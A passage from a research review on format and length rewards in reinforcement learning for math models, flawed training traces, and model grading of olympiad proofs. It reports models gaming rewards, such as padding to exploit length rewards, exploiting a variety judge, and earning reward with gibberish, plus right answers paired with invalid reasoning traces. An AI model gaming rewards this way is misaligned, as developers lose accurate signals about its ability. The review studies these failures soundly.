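This reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response without a valid box couldn't earn a positive total, whatever its length.

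For comparison, Xin and colleagues trained each model with a correctness reward, which was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
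| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematical training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Rewarding boxed answers regardless of correctness produced 77% to 91% of the correctness reward's gain in the three Qwen models and all of it in DeepSeekMath, but only 59% in the Llama model and 44% in Mathstral. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only and correctness runs were almost indistinguishable for the first 15 training steps, which accounted for about 85% of the improvement. The format-only run then levelled off.

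Xin and colleagues report that the combined reward reaches over 90% of the correctness reward's performance in every model. That figure compares final scores, so it includes what the model could do before training. Mathstral would have scored 72% on the same measure without any training. The combined reward produced 85% of the correctness reward's gain for the Llama model and 88% for Mathstral, which is still a lot for a reward that uses no answers.

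The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model seems to do better when trained with a reward for format and length than with a reward for correct answers, but more than half of the 3.8-point lead comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems. In a second run on different training problems, the model scored 40.0% on AIME with the format and length reward and 26.7% with the correctness reward. On MATH-500, a much larger set, it scored 73.0% with either reward.

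Models can also easily exploit a reward for length. When Xin and colleagues added a reward that simply rose with length to the correctness reward, 52.9% of responses were being cut off at the length limit by training step 54. Their own rule avoided this but sometimes still produced padding. In one published example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and the model has to find a nonzero x for which two changes give the same ratio of dogs. One change gives Denali 4x more dogs, and the other moves x dogs from Nate to Denali. The answer is 5. The model wrongly assumes that the ratio stays at 16 to 12, gets x = 0, writes that it will solve the problem "step by step again", and repeats the same equations over and over.

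### What the gains consist of

A format reward could raise a model's score in several ways. It could get the model to put answers that are already correct into a form the scoring software can read. It could help the model solve problems that it is able to solve but often doesn't, for instance because it rambles until it reaches its length limit. Or it could teach the model new mathematics, though a reward for putting answers in a box seems unlikely to do that.

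Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, provide the most useful data for separating these explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, repeated to fill each batch. The model could already do every step of the problem, though it sometimes failed at the last one, finding the cube root of 2048.

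Rewarding the right answer to this one problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as much as training on 1,209 problems (73.6%). Training with a format reward, given whenever the software could find a final answer, raised accuracy to 65.4%. The correctness reward outperformed the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and by an average of 5.8 points across six benchmarks.

Format reward produced most of the total gain, and other training with little or no useful information about right answers did nearly as well:

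| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Right answer rewarded | 72.8% |
| Any readable answer rewarded | 65.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| An absurd answer (929725) rewarded | 64.4% |
| A plausible wrong answer (4) rewarded | 57.0% |

The model almost never wrote 929725, so that run had almost no reward and relied mainly on the same term for varied output. When Wang and colleagues reduced the training problem to the cube root alone and rewarded the right answer, accuracy was 65.4%, the same as with the format reward. Even a correctness reward may therefore teach little beyond format if the problem is too simple.

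We can estimate how much of each gain came from more responses containing a usable box. Before training, 59.6% of the small model's responses on MATH-500 contained a box and 36.0% were right. If every right answer was in a box, 60.4% of the boxed answers were right. The format reward raised the share with a box to 96%. At the old success rate for boxed answers, that increase alone would have raised accuracy to 58.0% (0.96 × 60.4%), accounting for 22.0 of the 29.4 points gained. The table applies the same calculation to other runs, using Xin and colleagues' data for the larger model.

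| Model and reward | Responses with a usable box | MATH-500 accuracy | Share of gain from more usable boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, format | 60% → 96% | 36.0% → 65.4% | 75% |
| 1.5B, right answer, later checkpoint | 60% → 94% | 36.0% → 74.0% | 55% |
| 7B, format | 87% → 96% | 61.7% → 70.1% | 76% |
| 7B, right answers | 87% → 95% | 61.7% → 74.0% | 44% |

The calculation assumes that newly boxed answers were as likely to be right as the others. If they were mostly on harder problems, boxing explains less than calculated. But the two studies agree well, and in both, the correctness reward also made boxed answers more accurate.

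The small model rarely wrote right answers outside the answer box, where the scoring software would miss them. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a stronger model, QwQ-32B, look for the right answer anywhere in the response. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, about the same share as the scoring software. After training, both figures were about 74%.

The more likely problem is that the untrained model often never reached an answer. About 40% of its responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a Llama model. A reward for boxed answers favors responses that finish over those that repeat, which lets the model use skill it already had. The 7-billion-parameter model could achieve much of the improvement without training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a worked solution in its prompt, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 51.0%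 to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

Xin and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning draws out existing skill instead of adding new skill. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 64 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, the untrained model solved 94.0% of problems, and the trained versions solved 94.0% to 94.4%.

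The untrained model was already so close to 100% that this test could hardly detect new skill. On AIME, where scores had more room to rise, the model trained on right answers solved 73.3% of problems and the untrained one 63.3%, a difference of three problems. These runs were also short and used models from 2024 that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. They show that a large early gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned something new, but they don't rule out that longer training on right answers could teach it something new.

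### Random rewards and contaminated tests

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that even random rewards could improve a model's scores. One explanation they offered is that clipping may push the model towards reasoning patterns it already favours. Clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of each piece of text. Xin and colleagues turned clipping off to check whether their own gains depended on it. Rewarding format and length still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 36.6% to 55.0%, so a format reward can work without clipping, though this doesn't settle why random rewards might work.

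*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a format reward with the paper's own method, RENT, which rewards a model for being confident in what it writes. The comparison was meant to check that RENT did more than tidy up answers, and it used six models that had already learned to follow instructions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the format reward raised the models' scores by only 1.6 to 4.6 points, while RENT raised them by 3.3 to 7.5. The format reward's small gains are what we would expect if format rewards mainly help models that don't yet finish their answers properly.

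Even these small gains may have little to do with format. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward set randomly to 0 or 1.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
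| Confidence (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

The random and format rewards gave almost identical results, so the 2.6-point gain must come from something the two runs share, not from rewarding correct format. RENT's gains were larger, but except on GSM8K, the models trained on the test problems, though without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by a wide margin only for Mistral.

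Critics of such results have focused on the Qwen2.5 models, which may have already seen popular test problems. If a model has memorised an answer, any training that makes it finish its responses will raise its score, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Xin and colleagues therefore also used three test sets that Wu, Zhang and colleagues had judged clean in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Two of the sets came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 5.2% on the three sets before training, 14.6% after format-only training and 16.3% after training on right answers.

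The format reward achieved about 85% of the correctness reward's gain on the clean sets, close to the 91% on the older ones. If memorised answers had produced most of the format reward's gain, that share should have fallen much further. But the numbers are small. On AIME 2025, for example, both rewards took the model from one right answer out of 30 to five.

Evidence is mixed on whether results from Qwen models apply to other models. Rewarding format alone worked less well for Llama and Mathstral than for Qwen, but it worked as well as rewarding right answers for DeepSeekMath, which got only 1% of MATH-500 right before training. Wang and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH-500 accuracy from 40.8% to 43.2% by rewarding right answers to 1,209 problems. When they removed the reward and trained with only the term that encourages varied output, accuracy rose to 47.8%.

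If training starts from a model that often fails to finish, an experiment with a step grader needs a comparison run that rewards only format, because part of the step grader's gain could come from better layout. Rahman and colleagues' results are more persuasive than most because random rewards didn't improve their model.

### Right answers that a checker rejects

A correctness reward also depends on format, because software must recognise a right answer in order to reward it. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Prime Verifier, a widely used checker that compares answers by fixed rules. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and collected the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong by the checker. Two language models, judging independently, both found 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be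 right. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 confirmed 199.

More than 38% of the responses that the checker rejected were correct, but the study's summary describes this as more than 38% of the model's responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected, is much lower. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so the rate would be about 10% if nearly all the others passed and were correct.

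The most common cause was ordinary language in either the response or the known answer. Formatting differences, such as a missing space or a different delimiter, were second, and notation differences, such as an interval where the known answer has an inequality, were third. Such a checker might accept "x > 3" but reject "(3, ∞)", which describes the same numbers.

In training, these errors waste problems, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all the responses to it get the same reward. Early in one run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong on about 50% of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. So on roughly one problem in seven, the model being trained produced a right answer but got no credit for any of its attempts.

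Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. The table shows the effect of using it during reinforcement learning. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems they chose because the answers are hard for software to check.

| Model and checker used in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
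| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

Outside HardVerify-Math, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. This fits the theory that random false negatives mostly slow training down. But these errors aren't random, and the large gap on HardVerify-Math suggests that a model learns less about the kinds of answer its checker can't parse. The other benchmarks use rule-based scoring, which could reject some of the same answers and so may also hide part of TinyV's benefit.

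### Learning from flawed traces

Format can also stand in for correctness when a model learns by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example traces word by word, without a reward signal. If the traces contain false steps, we might expect the model to learn to reason badly.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all of which reached correct answers to competition problems. They then damaged the traces in different ways and trained a new copy of the model on each version. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks.

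| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Different traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
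| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues print an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.

Replacing 70% of the digits in the training traces lowered the score by only 4.3 points, while shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training. Li and colleagues sum this up as "Structure, not content, is what matters!" But shuffling also damages the substance, because it puts some steps before the ones they depend on, so the result doesn't show that only format matters. The model trained on fully shuffled traces learned the broken logic. Over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

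The corrupted digits are also less harmful than they look. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the right digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would assign the right digit the highest probability. If all digits are replaced, each one appears 10% of the time, so the frequencies no longer distinguish the right digit. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the drop from 62.0% to 2.7%.

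Real mistakes don't cancel out in this way. Traces that always sum an arithmetic series by squaring the number of terms would consistently train a model to use that rule. The traces with wrong final answers are closer to this case, and training on them lowered the score by only 3.2 points. But those traces came from a strong model and may have contained many valid steps before the first error.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared training on model-written traces with training on correct solutions written by people. After training on the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B reached at most 17% and 19% accuracy on MATH-500, no better than the untrained models did with four examples in the prompt. After training on traces from a larger Gemma model, both reached 23%. Gemma-2-2B did better with model-written traces than with human solutions even when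 every trace ended in a wrong answer.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that model-written traces are easier to learn from because they resemble what the model would write. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the human solutions, and training on the paraphrases improved accuracy. This is good evidence that format affects learning, since a faithful paraphrase changes the wording but not the mathematics.

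Correctness still mattered a great deal on Countdown, a harder task in which a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. There are no human solutions to compare with. Training on traces that reached the target improved the models about twice as much as training on traces that missed it.

| Model | Accuracy after training on wrong-answer traces | Accuracy after training on right-answer traces |
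|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

The untrained models could hardly do this task at all, so they had less existing skill for a flawed trace to draw out.

### Traces from the wrong problem

It is hard to say exactly how flawed a reasoning trace is when it is written in ordinary prose. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training 500-million-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it opened and closed squares, so software can check every line of a trace that the model writes.

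Models trained on correct traces found many more paths than models trained on the solutions alone. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on kinds of maze not in the training data.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on synthetic word problems and got a less surprising result. A typical problem describes how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then asks for the total number of organs in a marsh. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is between 0 and 22. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23.

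| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on another problem's traces still answers 82% of familiar problems correctly. But the model that writes no trace answers 88% correctly, so the irrelevant traces lowered accuracy here. It isn't clear why they helped in mazes.

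The scrambled traces did help. With the words and numbers of the first 30% of sentences jumbled together, the model still got 75% of 15-operation problems right, three times as many as without a trace. None of its traces passed the validity check, because each began with nonsense. But the later sentences were well formed, so the traces are better described as having an unreadable opening than as lacking valid reasoning.

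### Right answers with invalid traces

The most important result in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* is that even the model trained only on correct traces produced more invalid ones alongside right answers as problems got longer. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) with 23. The model had not been rewarded for flawed reasoning. Its traces became unreliable only because the problems were longer than those it had trained on.

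The 31.6% includes several kinds of failure. In 352 of the 750 traces, the software couldn't parse the text. Some of those failures may be matters of format, and counting none of the 352 as failures lowers the figure to 16.8%. Most of the other traces used the wrong quantity in a step, and the checker is strict about this. In one published example, each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh, which is 21. A trace that adds 21 manatees where it should add 21 salivary glands fails, even though the two numbers are equal by definition. A human grader might accept this as a routine substitution.

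Luck also plays a part. Always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because multiplying by 0 makes many answers 0. On the hardest problems, about 2,470 of the 4,096 responses had a wrong answer, an invalid trace, or both, and 750 of those, about 30%, had right answers with invalid traces. Luck could therefore account for up to half of these 750. Whether a right answer came from luck or from computation that the trace doesn't show makes no difference to a developer deciding whether to trust the trace.

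A reader would miss many of these failures, because about half of the 750 traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, and the mistake showed only on comparison with the problem. The model trained on correct traces also seemed to plan, since it almost never calculated anything it didn't need, but it learned this largely from its examples. When Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps.

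Rewarding right answers doesn't reliably repair the reasoning either. When Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their maze models with GRPO, the models found more paths, but their traces didn't consistently become more valid and in some cases became less so. Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case in their one-example run. After 1,860 training steps, the model's response to the sail problem mixed the right calculation with gibberish in several languages. The response still earned the reward, and the same model scored 74.0% on MATH-500 with readable responses.

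Imitating the form of good reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate without making its written reasoning valid. This may be acceptable if the user wants only a number and can check it another way, but not for a proof, where the reasoning is the product, or when a developer reads a trace to judge whether the model can be trusted.

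## How graders treat proofs that take another route

When a problem asks for a number, a checker can ignore the reasoning and still give full marks to a right answer reached by an unusual method. This doesn't work for proof problems, because many have no final answer, and even when there is one, a right answer can come with an invalid argument. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experts read the solutions that models wrote to contest problems with numerical answers. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

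A proof problem also tends to have several valid routes, and the grader may have seen only one. If graders mark down unconventional derivations, the effect should be easiest to find in full proofs.

### What counts as a different route

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, offer a definition. Two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

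- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as using coordinates or reasoning from theorems about the figure (synthetic geometry)

By this definition, the averaging and L-shaped-strip solutions to the odd-number sum clearly differ. A harder case is a solution that pairs 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on, to get five pairs that each add up to 20. It could count as a new set-up or as the averaging method in other words.

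To test whether people could apply the definition, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 competition problems. Two of 17 annotators, all with degrees in engineering-related fields, judged each pair independently. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest themselves. GPT-5.2, tested as a judge, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It disagreed with only 2 of the 64 labels the annotators had agreed on, so it must have matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. A model can therefore judge the clear cases, but its verdicts on borderline pairs are unreliable.

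Comparing the text of two solutions is a poor way to tell whether they take the same approach. Correct solutions to the same problem share many words whatever their method, with a median overlap of 61%, because they restate the same conditions and do the same setup. Light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make two solutions with the same approach less similar, by standard measures, than two with different approaches. Researchers therefore can't find unconventional proofs by looking for unfamiliar text.

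Lee and colleagues also used their judge to count approaches before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a bonus for different meaning | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| With a bonus for different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
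| With a bonus for different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

GRPO made both models' solutions less varied even though no step grader was involved. Rad and colleagues' equations predict this, and it confirms that a loss of unusual solutions during training isn't enough to show that a grader is biased. The three bonuses meant to preserve variety all left the larger model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. Rewarding the model based on the judge's verdict on variety didn't work either, because the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

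### Scoring proofs from 0 to 7

Olympiads usually mark each proof out of 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for testing how well models can grade proofs on this scale. It has 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its US counterpart (USAMO), with three proofs of each, by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

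Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable. Experts with olympiad or similar experience then scored the proofs. Their instructions were to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and give proper credit to valid alternatives. For the 41% of proofs that were each scored by two experts, the two marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

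The table shows how far several model graders' scores were from the experts' scores on average, in points out of 7, depending on what the graders received along with the problem and the proof.

| Grader | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
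| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

ProofGrader, the system that Ma and colleagues recommend, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its average error is 0.93. They also used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62, and the choices of a version of o3 that could only call a proof correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

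These figures partly measure whether the grader and the experts used the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, although the new schemes came from similar prompts. If a scheme undervalues an unconventional proof and both the expert and the model follow it, both give the proof too few marks, and the benchmark counts the model's grade as accurate because it matches the expert's.

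### Valid proofs marked down, wrong ones marked up

ProofGrader overscored 10.8% of the proofs by more than a point and underscored 12.2% by more than a point. To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs were off by two or more points.

Some valid proofs lost marks for errors in an abandoned first attempt. On a number theory problem from the 2023 Asia Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations and a false claim, then started again and gave a valid argument. Experts grade the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt, which could lower a correct proof's score nearly to zero. As with backtracking in thinking traces, the proof doesn't depend on the false lines.

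ProofAutoGrader, another prompt for grading olympiad proofs, explicitly instructs the grader to give full marks to a complete and correct solution, regardless of earlier discarded work. ProofGrader's main prompt doesn't mention discarded work. The prompt that generated its marking schemes specifies that only the best of several proofs should count, but also that marks should be deducted if the proofs contradict each other, which a false start and its replacement nearly always do.

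Other valid proofs lost marks for small errors. For a USAMO geometry problem, o3 wrote a sound proof using coordinates but mislabelled a point. A person can tell which point was meant and follow the rest of the proof, but ProofGrader treated every later claim about angles and lines as unjustified.

Some proofs that got too many marks had the same structure as the marking scheme, with the expected lemmas and final condition, but a false central claim. Others used an impressive framework without checking that it applied. In one, Gemini assigned heights to a set of paths and ordered them, but never showed that the paths don't cross, which the argument needed.

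In that last kind of error, ProofGrader tended to give too many marks to elaborate custom constructions, which are hardly a conventional way to solve a problem. This complicates the idea that graders distrust anything unfamiliar. Unusual work may gain marks when it looks sophisticated and lose them when it looks untidy, but fifty hand-picked proofs can't settle that.

A grader may also notice a flaw and excuse it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro grade the same proof 16 times. Experts had given the proof 5 out of 7, but Gemini gave it 7 every time. In one attempt, it noticed an off-by-one index that broke the induction, but dismissed the error as a transcription slip. Mathematicians make similar allowances for each other, and are often right to. But a mislabelled point can look much like a wrong index, and a grader has to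 work through the argument to tell whether either error breaks the proof.

If graders favoured familiar reasoning, they might also be too generous to proofs by their own model. The evidence is mixed. On ProofBench, Gemini scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high and o3's about right. DeepSeek-R1 scored its own proofs and Gemini's about a point too high each, while o3 scored its own 0.4 points too low. In a separate test by Dekoninck and colleagues, three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. A preference for familiar methods isn't needed to explain these results, because a model that makes a mistake when writing a proof may well miss the same mistake when reading one.

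### What a reference solution adds, and what it could cost

A reference solution can expose an error in a fluent proof because it shows the grader what a correct proof has to establish. On one Putnam problem, o3 graded a proof without the reference solution or marking scheme, called it essentially correct, and gave it 7 points. With both documents, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave 1 point. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs where the two scores differed most, by at least four points. Of these, 80% were well presented but had a fundamental error.

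The extra documents helped most with poor proofs and hard problems. For proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3's scores were 1.7 points higher without the documents than with them. On problems that o3 couldn't solve itself, the difference was 1.4 points.

Giving the grader a reference solution could anchor it, meaning that it treats the reference as the way the proof ought to go. The best evidence against a large anchoring effect is that o3 gave proofs worth 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points more when it had the reference and the scheme. But this is an average over all routes. It would still be 0.8 if 80% of good proofs followed the reference and gained 1.1 points while the other 20% lost 0.4.

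Reference solutions seem to matter much less when graders only mark a proof correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues tested eight models on 292 proofs, with and without a reference solution.

| Judge | Accuracy without the reference | Accuracy with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.2% |
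| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 75.4% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. This is consistent with the ProofBench results, because a grader needs only one flaw to call a proof incorrect but has to judge how far the proof got to give it 3 points out of 7.

Two effects could also cancel out in the accuracy figure. About 105 of the 292 proofs were correct. Suppose the reference helped a judge catch eight more wrong proofs but also led it to reject eight valid ones that took another route. Accuracy wouldn't change, but the false-negative rate would rise by almost eight percentage points. Reporting the two error rates separately would show whether this happened.

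Ospanov and colleagues show another way that extra documents can do harm. They inserted errors into reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to produce 48 flawed proofs, which two experts scored. Three of the models they tested, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2.5, agreed with the experts less when they had the reference solution and the marking scheme. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.5 gave a worthless proof an average of 0.7 points out of 7 over 16 attempts without the documents, but gave it full marks every time with them.

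Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to graders comparing the proof with the marking scheme item by item. If the scheme has points for applying Hall's theorem, a result about matching people to objects, the grader finds the theorem's name in the proof and awards the points, even if the proof applies it to the wrong objects. They say larger models don't have this problem, but in one of their own examples, Gemini 3 Pro correctly withholds the points for a faulty definition, then gives full marks for the two later parts that depend on it.

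The two conditions also differed in how the grader assigned marks. With the marking scheme, the grader scored each item separately, and without it, the grader gave one overall mark. Scoring the items separately could cause much of the inflation by itself.

Every flawed proof in this study began as the official solution, so they all follow the official route closely. The study is therefore a hard test of whether graders can reject a flawed proof that looks familiar, but it doesn't test how they treat proofs that take another route.

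### What graders are told about alternatives

The prompts differ a lot in how they handle a proof that doesn't follow the scheme. ProofGrader's flexible version puts mathematical validity first and treats the scheme as only advice. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader looks for steps that do the same job as the scheme's checkpoints and awards the corresponding points. In the strict version, the grader must award points according to the scheme.

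An invented scheme for the odd-number sum gives 2 points for counting the terms, 2 for finding their average and 3 for multiplying. Under the flexible prompt, the grid solution gets all 7 points because showing that the strips exactly cover a 10-by-10 grid substitutes for all three checkpoints. A grader that applies the strict prompt literally will find no average and no count of the terms.

| Prompt or system | Complete proof by another route | Partial progress by another route |
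|---|---|---|
| ProofGrader, flexible | Credit for steps that do the same job | Credit for steps that do the same job |
| ProofGrader, strict | Acknowledged as valid, but scored by the scheme | Scored by the scheme |
| ProofAutoGrader | Full marks if rigorous | Usually none, unless the guidelines list it |
| MathArena template | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RefGrader | Compared with the most similar known solutions | Scored on a scheme based on those solutions |

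Ma and colleagues compared their two versions, both with the reference and the scheme. Bias is the average amount by which the grader's score exceeds the experts'. The last columns show how well the grader ranks proofs of the same problem, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts.

| Grader | Error: flexible | Error: strict | Bias: flexible | Bias: strict | Ranking: flexible | Ranking: strict |
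|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that strong graders do better with flexible instructions and weaker ones with strict instructions. The strict prompt lowered all three models' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helped the two that had been too generous, but it made all three slightly worse at ranking proofs. If the strict prompt had removed only undeserved marks, the ranking should have improved. One possible explanation is that it also lowered the marks of valid proofs that took another route, but they don't break the scores down by route, and the differences are small.

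In the earlier table, Gemini and several other graders did better with the scheme alone than with both documents. But the scheme-only prompt was strict and the prompt with both documents was flexible, so the gap may not be entirely due to the reference distracting the graders. For Gemini, using the strict prompt with both documents removes about half of the gap.

Ospanov and colleagues report that their own method, MABGrader, agrees with experts 26% better than ProofGrader. The ProofGrader prompt they print is the strict one, so the comparison doesn't cover the version designed for alternative routes. MABGrader has a model argue for each score from 0 to 7, then judge how well each argument holds up against the reference. It resolves ties in favour of the lower score. This corrected a lot of over-scoring, but it seems risky for unconventional proofs. If the arguments for 5 and 7 both look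 plausible because the judge can't fully follow the method, the proof gets 5.

To grade proofs that take another route, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, gathered a large set of reference solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics. A model sorts the solutions to each problem into groups, finds the group most similar to the proof being graded, divides a solution from that group into its main ideas and distributes 7 points among them. They reasoned that a model that can solve a problem one way isn't thereby able to judge an incomplete attempt at solving it another way. They report that RefGrader agrees with human marks better than a single prompt without references, which gave weak and partial proofs too many points.

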